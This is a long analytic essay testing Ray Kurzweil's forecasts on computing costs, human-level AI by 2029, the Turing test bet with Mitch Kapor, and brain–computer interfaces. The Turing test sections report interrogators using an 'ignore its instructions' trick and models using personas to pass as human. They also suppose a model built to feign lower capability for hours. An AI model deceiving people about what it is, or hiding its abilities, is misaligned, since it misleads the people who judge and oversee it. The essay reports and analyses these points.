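Kurzweil's curve accounts for about a seventh of the total yearly gain, though this share is rough because the rates come from different periods. If budgets stopped growing, the yearly gain would fall from 16-fold to about 4.5-fold, and probably further, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms.

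*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips explain only about 1.5-fold of that, so the rest must come from better algorithms and other savings, such as lower profit margins. The paper also found that much of the progress on hard benchmarks required more expensive models, so the newest abilities keep getting more expensive even as the price of existing ones falls.

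### How long spending can keep growing

Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024 and rose by 63 percent in 2025, so growth was already slowing.

Training is also outgrowing the supply of chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing used in the largest training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew at the same rate as chip sales, doubling every nine months. If both trends continued, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest training run would double every year. Starting from 5 percent, that share would reach 100 percent in a little over four years.

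For now, enough hardware exists to keep up with the trend. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of its top speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ calculations, ten times as many as the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4. If the record grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach roughly that level at the end of 2026. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but staying on trend would take more than twice that. Companies could make up the difference with longer runs or by linking several sites, but only for a while.

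Money is likely to limit the growth of training runs before long. Epoch's older dashboard projected that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. If the cost then grew 3.5 times a year, one run would cost more than $500 billion in 2032. No company could pay that unless AI was already earning enormous sums. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a newsletter that collects other people's estimates, cites figures of $120 billion a year for revenue from language models and $2 trillion for total investment by the big cloud companies by the end of 2026.

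Electricity seems more likely to delay particular sites than to stop growth everywhere. The International Energy Agency projects that data centers will use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. They take about two years to build, so companies have to start most of the sites they want for 2029 by the end of 2027.

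Memory may be a tighter limit. Blockworks reports that the price of ordinary memory chips rose tenfold in a year. Epoch's price data stop at the end of 2025, so its doubling time could lengthen when it adds 2026. Memory was already falling behind, because its speed doubles about every four years, while calculation speed doubles every 2.3 years. A chip that waits for data wastes its extra speed, so Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a new index that also rates chips by their memory and the links between chips.

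Epoch expects the main trends to last through 2030, which is plausible if the growth in training slows somewhat. Comparable trends cannot last until 2045. The 2029 forecast therefore benefits from a surge in spending that will almost certainly have ended well before the predicted merger.

### What more computing buys

Researchers know fairly precisely how more computing improves a language model's basic skill, which is predicting the next piece of a text. These regularities are called scaling laws. In the best-known version, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which takes its name from the model Chinchilla, the prediction error is roughly

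error = E + k × C^(−0.15)

C is the computing used in training, assuming the company divides it well between a larger model and more data. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error, so a millionfold increase leaves about an eighth of it. The improvement is predictable, but far from proportional to the increase in computing.

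A small drop in error can still greatly change what a model can do. Predicting the last line of a proof, for example, may require following the whole argument. Scaling laws don't predict when such abilities will appear, and nobody has a formula that converts prediction error into intelligence.

Since 2024, companies have also used computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it can use more computing on harder questions. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. Since then, the best scores on Epoch's capability index have risen by 14 points a year, while the best scores among models that don't reason this way have risen by 6. Both kinds ran on the same chips, so cheaper hardware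 can't explain the difference.

This supports part of Kurzweil's argument, because long reasoning is practical only when computing is cheap. But the gains depended on somebody finding a new way to use that computing, which nobody could have predicted from a chart of prices. The index also rises by a steady number of points as the computing behind it multiplies, much like the chess ratings in Thorstad's argument.

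### Whether a brain's worth of computing was the right threshold

AI had brain-scale hardware well before it had human-level ability. By the essay's figures, three H100 chips, which together cost about $92,000 in 2023, could perform more than 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. A $1,600 gaming card came close to Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴. Yet the language models of that year were unreliable at simple sums.

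Kurzweil's estimate may also be too high. One reader of the essay argued for fewer than 10 calculations per second at each connection in the brain, rather than 200. That would lower the total at least tenfold and lengthen the delay between hardware and ability further. But a thousand dollars does not yet buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a brain. At the end of 2025, a thousand dollars' worth of average AI chips performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. At Epoch's rate, that would reach 10¹⁶ around 2036.

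The comparison with a brain also leaves out the computation needed for learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second does about 10²⁵ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or fifty times as many. Using Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's speed, it took about five thousand times as many. People have the advantage of starting with a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Training a mind with present methods has turned out to take much more hardware than running one.

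Kurzweil's threshold roughly matched when ambitious experiments became affordable, but it doesn't point specifically to 2029. The year a brain's worth of computing becomes affordable depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, the number format and the buyer's budget, and reasonable choices give dates from before 2023 to 2036.

### What to measure by the end of 2029

By Epoch's measure, an average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. Four more years of data will allow a fair test of the curve.

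| Time per doubling | Growth by the end of 2029 | Bit-operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months, Kurzweil's 2024 book | 8 times | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 18 months, Kurzweil's average since 1939 | 6.3 times | 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 21 months, Epoch's newest estimate | 4.9 times | 6.9 × 10¹² |
| 28 months, the slow end of Epoch's range | 3.4 times | 4.8 × 10¹² |

A result near 9 × 10¹² or higher would show that the long-run curve is holding. A result below about 5 × 10¹² would be strong evidence that growth has slowed, even if manufacturers keep announcing record speeds in smaller and smaller number formats. One or two flat years wouldn't be enough to show a slowdown, since 2023 was flat too.

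AI's progress after spending growth slows will be even more informative. If Epoch's capability index keeps rising by 14 points a year once training budgets level off, cheaper chips and better algorithms can sustain progress into the 2030s, as Kurzweil's forecast requires. If the index's rise slows sharply, much of the progress since 2020 came from an increase in spending that can't be repeated.

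## Whether human-level AI will arrive by 2029

AI could pass for a person in a five-minute chat by early 2025, four years ahead of Kurzweil's date. The two-hour interviews in his bet with Mitch Kapor are a much harder test, and his newer standard of expertise in thousands of fields is harder still. People who agree about what today's AI can do may therefore disagree about whether 2029 is too late or too early.

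### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the stakes as $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kurzweil (2002) published the rules that April in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges interview four candidates by text message. One candidate is a computer, and the other three are people the judges don't know. Each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then labels each candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human.

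To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The ranking rule is stricter than it looks, because a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would still fail almost half the time. The judges would in effect be ranking the four candidates at random. Without ties, the computer would have to come first or second, which would happen half the time. Ties count in its favor and raise its chance of passing to 9 in 16, or about 56 percent.

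The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. The table shows the perfect imitator's chances, assuming the trials are independent and judges call only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

| Trials the computer must pass | Chance for a perfect imitator |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92 percent |
| At least two of three | 59 percent |
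| All three | 18 percent |

The rules, read literally, seem to let a single pass win the bet. A three-person committee writes the detailed procedures. Its members are Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person those two choose. Their decision on whether one pass is enough could affect the outcome more than another year of progress in AI.

Kurzweil can also call for a session before the final test in 2029 if he pays for it, although the foundation need not hold more than two of these early sessions. In June 2014, after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines as the first program to pass a Turing test, Kurzweil said that he had not won the bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). The bet was still open in October 2025.

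Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about what a computer could learn from text. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they learn. A program trained on books would lack that knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the gap by asking about the body, the senses and the emotions. Kurzweil answered that language can express everything in human thought, so "no set of tricks" would get a machine through a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. Experiments with language models have since raised problems for both arguments.

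### What short Turing tests have found

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the most careful experiments. They reported the first results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer test in the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

The study included 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with two "witnesses" on a split screen for up to five minutes, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI, and then judged which was the person. Interrogators who can't tell the two apart should choose the AI about half the time.

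The researchers gave some models only basic instructions and background information. They also told others to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experiment included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the interrogators. The researchers recruited 205 new online participants for the fifteen-minute version and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

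| AI witness | Chosen as the human after five minutes | After fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73 percent | Not included |
| GPT-5 with the persona | Not included | 59 percent |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56 percent | 56 percent |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38 percent | Not included |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36 percent | Not included |
| ELIZA | 23 percent | 17 percent |
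| GPT-4o without it | 21 percent | Not included |

Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human almost three times out of four. Even the students, who could ask each other about campus life, made this mistake 69 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the rest.

Extra time may have helped a little. Among online participants, Llama's rate fell from 65 percent in the five-minute test to 56 percent in the longer one, but with about 150 games in each group, a drop of that size could easily be chance. The rate looks the same in both columns because the five-minute figure also includes students, who did not take part in the longer test.

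The results went against Kapor's argument. Questions about human experience were among the least effective at identifying the machine, probably because models learn from text in which many people describe falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. Few used these methods, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

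Kurzweil's argument hasn't held up much better. In 2025 GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 both passed the Turing test without having human-level intelligence in his sense. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games and made small talk in 61 percent. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. He thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

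Kurzweil could fairly reply that a five-minute chat with an untrained interrogator isn't a properly designed test, but then passing it is also weak evidence for his forecast.

Other short tests have produced similar results when people type. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent when it was a bot. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Finnish judges were nevertheless right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This result is consistent with random guessing, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

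It is harder for a machine to pass as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87 percent of the time and the best artificial system 38 percent of the time. In Chinese, the figures were 70 and 37 percent. This won't affect the bet, which uses only text, but it shows how much a text-only test helps a machine.

The bet's interviews last two hours, eight times as long as the longest San Diego test, and the judge talks to one candidate at a time. The judge can return to an earlier story to look for contradictions, or teach the candidate a new game and see how well it learns. Jones and Bergen recommend tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback. Nobody can predict from a fifteen-minute chat how a model would do under those conditions, though today's models are also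 much stronger than GPT-5.

### Expertise in every field

Kurzweil's newer standard avoids the problem of judges who are easy to fool. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, he defines AGI as a single system that matches the experts in all fields at once, and says that AI hasn't quite reached that point. On Moonshots in January 2026, he asked for "thousands" of fields instead. An AI that mastered 4,500 out of 5,000 fields would meet this looser standard but not the stricter one, which requires it to match experts even in its weakest field.

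AI is already better than an ordinary expert at proving theorems, one of its strongest skills. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove. But unlike most expert work, a proof answers an exact question, and a computer can check each step. A doctor or a lawyer often has to begin by finding out what the problem is, and may never learn whether the answer was right.

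The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this kind of uncertainty. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

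Going from almost nothing to 70 percent in eight months is remarkable, and it weakens the claim that AI can only repeat what it has seen in training. The gap between the two November scores shows that the model had the ability but needed people to set up the right conditions. Similarly, giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success in the Turing tests. Bergen suspects that such models can seem human but are less able to work out for themselves what that takes. A model that does well only after people have prepared the task is still useful, but it isn't doing an expert's whole job.

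Learning a small game is also much easier than learning a profession over several years. Even Patel concedes that today's models still can't learn on the job as people do. A model might make up for this by starting with more knowledge than any employee acquires, but that works less well for knowledge that exists only inside one company or that people pick up only by doing the work.

In June 2026 Kurzweil named two things that AI still lacked: a grasp of physics and affordable household robots. A household robot needs a grasp of physics to predict what will happen when it tips a jug or pulls on a stuck drawer. The "coffee test", named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. In July 2025 users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 39 percent chance that somebody would build such a robot before 2029. Passing the test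 would not show that household robots are affordable, because a laboratory could pass with a very expensive machine.

Household robots are a strange requirement for AGI if the term means matching people at mental work. An AI could be the world's best physicist without being able to load a dishwasher. Kurzweil's forecast is considerably harder to fulfill if he counts robots as part of human-level AI. If he mentioned them only as something still to come, their absence in 2029 wouldn't count against him.

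Some people think AGI already exists. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said so on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasts this claim with recent research papers that found AI hadn't reached AGI and proposed new ways to measure it. Huang isn't neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, but the main problem is that AGI has no agreed definition.

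More fundamentally, it may be wrong to compare AI with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports that an article in *Science* that August called on researchers to stop asking whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Dropping that question is sensible when evaluating a product, but it doesn't help to judge Kurzweil's forecast, which is itself a comparison with humans.

### What forecasters expect, and what they were asked

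Small changes in a question can move a forecast by decades. A 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences included some questions about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, later extended) gives median dates of 2056 or later for tasks and 2106 or later for occupations.

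These answers can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task also beats them at every occupation. Yet asking about occupations produced dates about fifty years later. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing any one task than replacing a surgeon.

Both questions also have stricter criteria than Kurzweil's forecast, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. In an earlier set of surveys, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. The surveys before 2016 that asked for probabilities gave median dates between 2035 and 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, by various definitions.

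One of those surveys asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI specifically about the Turing test, and the median date they gave for AI passing it was 2040. Most were enthusiasts, who would be expected to be too optimistic, but their date was about 15 years too late if a five-minute test counts. They may still be right if only something like Kurzweil's two-hour test counts. AI Impacts notes that respondents may have understood the milestone in different ways.

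Forecasting platforms publish more recent estimates. Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, whether an AI would pass the test in the Long Bet before 2030. Metaculus (2022) asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* on Manifold, another forecasting site, depends on who officially wins. The table compares these forecasts with others from the same sites.

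| Question | Where and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI pass the Long Bet test before 2030? | Metaculus, October 2025, 525 forecasters | 85 percent |
| Will Kurzweil win the bet? | Manifold, July 2025 | 60 percent |
| When will an AI pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test? | Metaculus, October 2025, 175 forecasters | May 2029 |
| Will machine intelligence reach parity with humans before 2040? | Metaculus, October 2025, about 2,700 forecasters | 96 percent |
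| Will an AI turn $100,000 into $1 million online in a few months before 2030? | Metaculus, October 2025, 65 forecasters | 13 percent |
| Will a robot pass the coffee test before 2029? | Manifold, July 2025 | 39 percent |

The forecasts are more than a year old and predate nearly all of the 2026 results, so forecasters would probably give earlier dates and higher chances today. The differences between the answers are still useful because the forecasters on each site had seen much the same AI.

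The estimate of May 2029 for the adversarial test is a median, so those forecasters saw about an even chance that an AI would pass by then. They can't have put the chance by the end of 2029 much higher, yet the other group gave an AI an 85 percent chance of passing the similar-sounding Long Bet test. The gap may come from the words "informed" and "adversarial", which suggest judges who know how to catch a machine, or from differences between the two groups.

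Manifold's lower figure makes sense because its question requires the Long Now Foundation to arrange the test and announce Kurzweil as the winner, and no other Turing test counts. Even an AI that imitated people perfectly could lose under a strict reading of the rules. For the same reason, the 85 percent on Metaculus looks too high, unless the committee lets one successful trial decide the bet or the judges find the computer more human than the people, as interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

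The $1 million question gets the lowest probability, but very few people could make that much from $100,000 in a few months, so an AI could be as good as a typical expert in every field and still fail. The question does test whether an AI can run a project for months without a costly mistake, which exams and chats do not. Forecasters in 2025 were evidently much less confident about this ability than about conversation.

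### The conference at Stanford

Kurzweil often tells a story to show how far expert opinion has moved. He says that after he published the 2029 forecast, Stanford University organized a conference of AI experts to assess it, and that the experts thought human-level AI would take a hundred years.

Kurzweil's accounts of the conference vary. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he dated it to 1999 and said that in the organizers' poll, the average answer was a hundred years and 20 percent of the experts said never. He told Science Friday that about a thousand people came and that everybody agreed it would happen. In his 2025 talk in Barcelona, he dated the conference to 2000 and said that several hundred experts attended, about 80 percent of whom agreed with him that AGI would come.

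Kurzweil spoke at a conference at Stanford in April 2000. Kevin Kelly, who also took part, writes in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized it to discuss the question in that title. An attendee, csy, writes in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* on the technology site Slashdot that the hall was so full that some of the audience had to watch by video from a second room.

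According to csy, the speakers disagreed widely about timing. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, thought intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100, because software had not improved at the pace of Moore's law. He also warned that predictions thirty years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them. No speaker thought intelligent machines were impossible, but Hofstadter admitted that he hadn't invited any serious naysayers.

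The account doesn't mention a poll about AI. A reader who attended described several shows of hands, but they were about whether nanotechnology would favor attack or defense. AI Impacts' list of surveys includes nothing from Stanford in 1999 or 2000. It does include a 1972 survey in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 AI and computer scientists about human-level AI, so Kurzweil's description of the Stanford poll as the first of AI experts worldwide is also doubtful.

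No record of the poll has turned up. Kurzweil may be remembering the hundred-year figure from the conference's title, since 2100 was a century away. He may also have confused the poll with a later one. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) describes an informal poll at a 2006 conference, in which 41 percent of respondents said it would take more than fifty years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

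That poll supports the story's point that many academics interested in AI thought Kurzweil's date was far too early, even if the Stanford poll never took place. But the story shouldn't count as a measurement of expert opinion in 2000, and his claim that "everybody agreed that this would happen" is hard to reconcile with his own figure of 20 percent who said it never would.

### Late, about right or early

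For short conversations, 2029 was too late. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test by March 2025, and GPT-5 later passed one of fifteen minutes.

2029 looks about right for the bet with Kapor. Models have improved greatly since those experiments, and developers have three more years to prepare one for long interviews. The procedure may be the greater risk to Kurzweil. AI companies train their models to be helpful and knowledgeable, so someone would have to build or adapt one that can pretend for hours to be less capable than it is. The committee would also have to settle the rules that Kurzweil and Kapor left open.

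The date is also reasonable for expert-level ability in most kinds of mental work. AI has reached or passed that level in mathematics, and its rapid gains on unfamiliar games suggest that other fields could follow quickly. It might reach that level in most fields before 2029 if automated research speeds up progress, but it could miss the date if learning on the job requires a new idea rather than more computing.

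Human-level AI will probably not arrive by 2029 if it has to match experts in every field, and almost certainly not if the standard includes affordable robots that can do ordinary housework. General agreement that it has arrived is unlikely by then under any definition. Huang and the researchers who disagreed with him in March 2026 were judging the same machines by different definitions, and better machines won't make them agree on one.

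## Whether brains can be joined to computers by 2045

By the end of 2026, dozens of paralyzed people had used brain implants to type, speak or control a computer. Most of these implants use a thousand electrodes or fewer to read signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and they send no signals back. Kurzweil's merger needs devices that exchange signals with much of the neocortex and that healthy people would accept. Nobody has built a robot that could exchange signals on that scale, even for a mouse.

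### Nanobots in the capillaries

Kurzweil has described much the same mechanism for over twenty years. In 2003 he called nanobots "a significant improvement" on surgical implants, according to a press release from Subsense (2026), a company he now advises. He repeated the idea in an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he expects "robots the size of molecules" to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. He compared this to having a phone in your brain.

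The nanobots would sit beside neurons in the upper layers of the neocortex, detect when they fire, and transmit this activity by radio to computers outside the body. Artificial neurons in the cloud would process the signals and send back new ones, which the nanobots would use to make the person's neurons fire. If this worked, the person would experience the computer's contribution as part of their own thinking.

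For this plan to work, the robots must get out of the blood and into brain tissue, find the right neurons, and run for years without overheating them. They need a power source, and they must be able to detect when a single neuron fires and to make a single neuron fire. The link to the cloud must carry all the data. The immune system has to tolerate the robots, and doctors need a way to remove them when they fail or become obsolete.

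### The most detailed proposal

In *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019), Martins, Angelica and colleagues tried to work out what connecting human brains to the cloud would involve, and proposed three kinds of robot. The twelve authors include Robert Freitas, who has designed medical nanorobots on paper since the 1990s, and Amara Angelica of Kurzweil Technologies.

| Robot | Where it would sit | Number | Total volume |
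|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | Inside every neuron, near where its signals start | 86 billion | 0.9 cm³ |
| Gliabot | Inside every glial cell, a type of cell that supports neurons | 85 billion | 0.8 cm³ |
| Synaptobot | Beside the synapses, the connections between neurons | 24 to 242 trillion | 12 to 121 cm³ |

A synaptobot would be about 0.8 micrometers (0.0008 millimeters) across. That is well over a hundred times the width of a typical protein, so describing it as "the size of molecules" is misleading. A robot as small as a molecule would have no room for a computer.

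Doctors would inject the robots into the blood, which would carry them to the brain's capillaries. The robots would then have to cross the blood-brain barrier, a lining of tightly joined cells that most drugs can't get through. White blood cells can squeeze through with help from the cells they pass between, and Martins and colleagues suggest that the robots could do the same or look for natural gaps. But the gaps they cite are only half a micrometer wide, and the carriers that would deliver the synaptobots are about three micrometers long. The plan calls for a trillion carriers, each making ten trips with 24 synaptobots per trip.

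The robots would also take up space. The paper gives 1 to 10 percent of an organ's volume as the safe range and puts the synaptobots at up to 9 percent of the brain. Optical fiber to carry the data would add 30 cubic centimeters. With one robot per synapse, the robots and fiber would take up about 153 cubic centimeters, or 11 percent of the brain, which is above the safe range. With one robot for every ten synapses, they would take up 3 percent.

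Reading every synapse in one person's brain would produce about 55,000 trillion bits per second. The Atlantic cable that the paper mentions carries 160 trillion bits per second, so transmitting the data would take about 345 such cables.

Heat could be a problem too. Each synaptobot's computer could perform about 100 million operations per second. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit set by physics. If each operation erased a single bit, 242 trillion robots working at full speed would give off at least 72 watts, while the brain itself gives off 15 to 25. The robots could stay cool by idling most of the time or by using computers that avoid erasing information, but such computers exist only as early prototypes.

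Kurzweil's forecast doesn't require a system this large. If the robots read only the 21.5 billion neurons of the neocortex, ignoring individual synapses, and each neuron fired once a second, they would send 280 billion bits per second, based on the roughly 13 bits per signal that the paper's figures imply. That is 200,000 times less than the larger system would send. A good short data link today uses about a trillionth of a joule per bit, so sending this data would produce only about 0.3 watts of heat. A modest version of the merger therefore seems physically possible.

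The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to make the robots. Martins and colleagues expect "nanofactories" to build them from diamond-like materials, but no nanofactory exists. They also work out in far more detail how to read the brain than how to write to it, though Kurzweil's plan depends equally on both.

"Human Brain/Cloud Interface", a 2019 paper, calls it "conceivable" that tiny robots linking brains to computers will arrive within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. Kurzweil's date falls in that range, but the paper's calculations can't support it because they are estimates of how many robots a brain would need, not of how long it would take to invent one.

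### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has the best-known program. A surgeon removes a small circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads with 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, received the first implant in January 2024. The company had 12 participants by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted by Human Progress. In November, Neuralink said it had more than 30.

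Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. Researchers measure this control in bits per second. Picking the right square on a grid of a thousand conveys about ten bits, so ten bits per second is roughly one correct click per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one participant exceeded ten bits per second in his first week, which makes him about as fast as an ordinary person with a mouse. Others type up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements.

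The early implants lost many of their connections. Only 10 to 15 percent of Arbaugh's electrodes were still working by August 2024, and 39 percent of the second patient's worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh could still use a computer well because engineers improved the software that interprets the remaining signals.

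Synchron, a rival company, makes an implant that doesn't require opening the skull. Doctors thread a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck until it rests in a large vein beside the motor cortex. Ten people received it in the company's first two trials, in Australia and the United States. Of existing devices, it comes closest to Kurzweil's idea of reaching the brain through the blood vessels. But because it stays inside the vein, it picks up the blurred activity of many neurons at once, which is enough for clicks and simple menu choices. It is also too wide to enter the capillaries, as the nanobots would have to, because a capillary is narrower than a hair.

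The best results so far are in speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the mouth and tongue. When he tries to speak, software works out the words. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute, and kept a full-time job. In formal tests the software got more than 99 percent of the words right.

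Implants have become more reliable since 2023, but not faster. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier speeds of 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. The second system, from 2023, got about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute.

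| System | People implanted | Hardware | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | 1,024 electrodes | More than 10 bits per second; typing at 40 words per minute |
| Synchron | 10 in its first two trials | 16 electrodes | Clicks and menu choices |
| Speech implant used at home | 1 | 256 electrodes | 56 words per minute |
| Mandarin speech implant | 1 | Two wireless implants | 80 characters per minute, or 110 when she speaks silently |

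The Mandarin result is very new. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that the team announced it on 26 November, before publishing a paper. The patient had received her implants, including one that reads the signals behind Mandarin's tones, in September.

Paradromics, an American company, reports a data rate of more than 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*, over 20 times Neuralink's initial figure. The test was on sheep: researchers played them sequences of tones and measured how well the implant's signals identified what the sheep had heard. This is a good test of the hardware, but it doesn't show that a person could deliberately send 200 bits per second. In 2026, the company's first participant began using its implant to speak in real time, as Paradromics announced that September.

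All the systems in the table decode attempts to move or speak. Scientists have understood the motor cortex in outline for decades, and a patient can practice by trying the same movement repeatedly. Reading an abstract thought is much harder, because nobody knows which neurons stand for which ideas, and the mapping probably differs from person to person.

Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it. The most successful devices for writing are cochlear implants, which use about 20 electrodes each and have given some hearing to more than a million people. But they stimulate the nerve from the ear, where the code is fairly simple, rather than the neocortex. In 2021 researchers in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognize some letters from the flashes of light the electrodes produced, which is still far from sending someone an idea.

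### Ways into the brain without surgery

The published experiment closest to Kurzweil's proposal came from MIT in November 2025. In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, Yadav and colleagues attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and injected them into the veins of mice. Monocytes naturally cross the blood-brain barrier to reach inflamed tissue, and they carried the devices with them. When the researchers shone near-infrared light through the skull, the devices turned it into electricity and stimulated nearby neurons with a precision of about 30 micrometers.

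The experiment solved two problems that Martins and colleagues had only discussed: getting devices across the blood-brain barrier and powering them from outside the body. The devices didn't need to steer because they were attached to cells that naturally travel to inflamed tissue. But they only went to a place that the researchers had deliberately inflamed. They could stimulate neurons but couldn't read them, and the light activated a whole cluster of devices at once, so the researchers couldn't stimulate each neuron separately. Light also has much further to travel in a human head than in a mouse's. The team hopes to begin clinical trials within about three years, probably for brain diseases in which inflammation is already present.

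Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, aims to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons, and to communicate by ultrasound. It raised about $250 million in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. At launch, it described research goals rather than a working device. Existing ultrasound methods for reading the brain track blood flow, which lags behind neurons' activity by a second or more. The molecules would have to make the neurons' own signals quickly detectable by ultrasound.

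Ultrasound also has an advantage in supplying power. Martins and colleagues describe "neural dust", a proposal for free-floating sensors 10 to 100 micrometers across. By their figures, ultrasound can deliver more than ten million times as much power as radio waves at that scale. A nanobot that relied on radio alone, as Kurzweil suggests, would be at a severe disadvantage.

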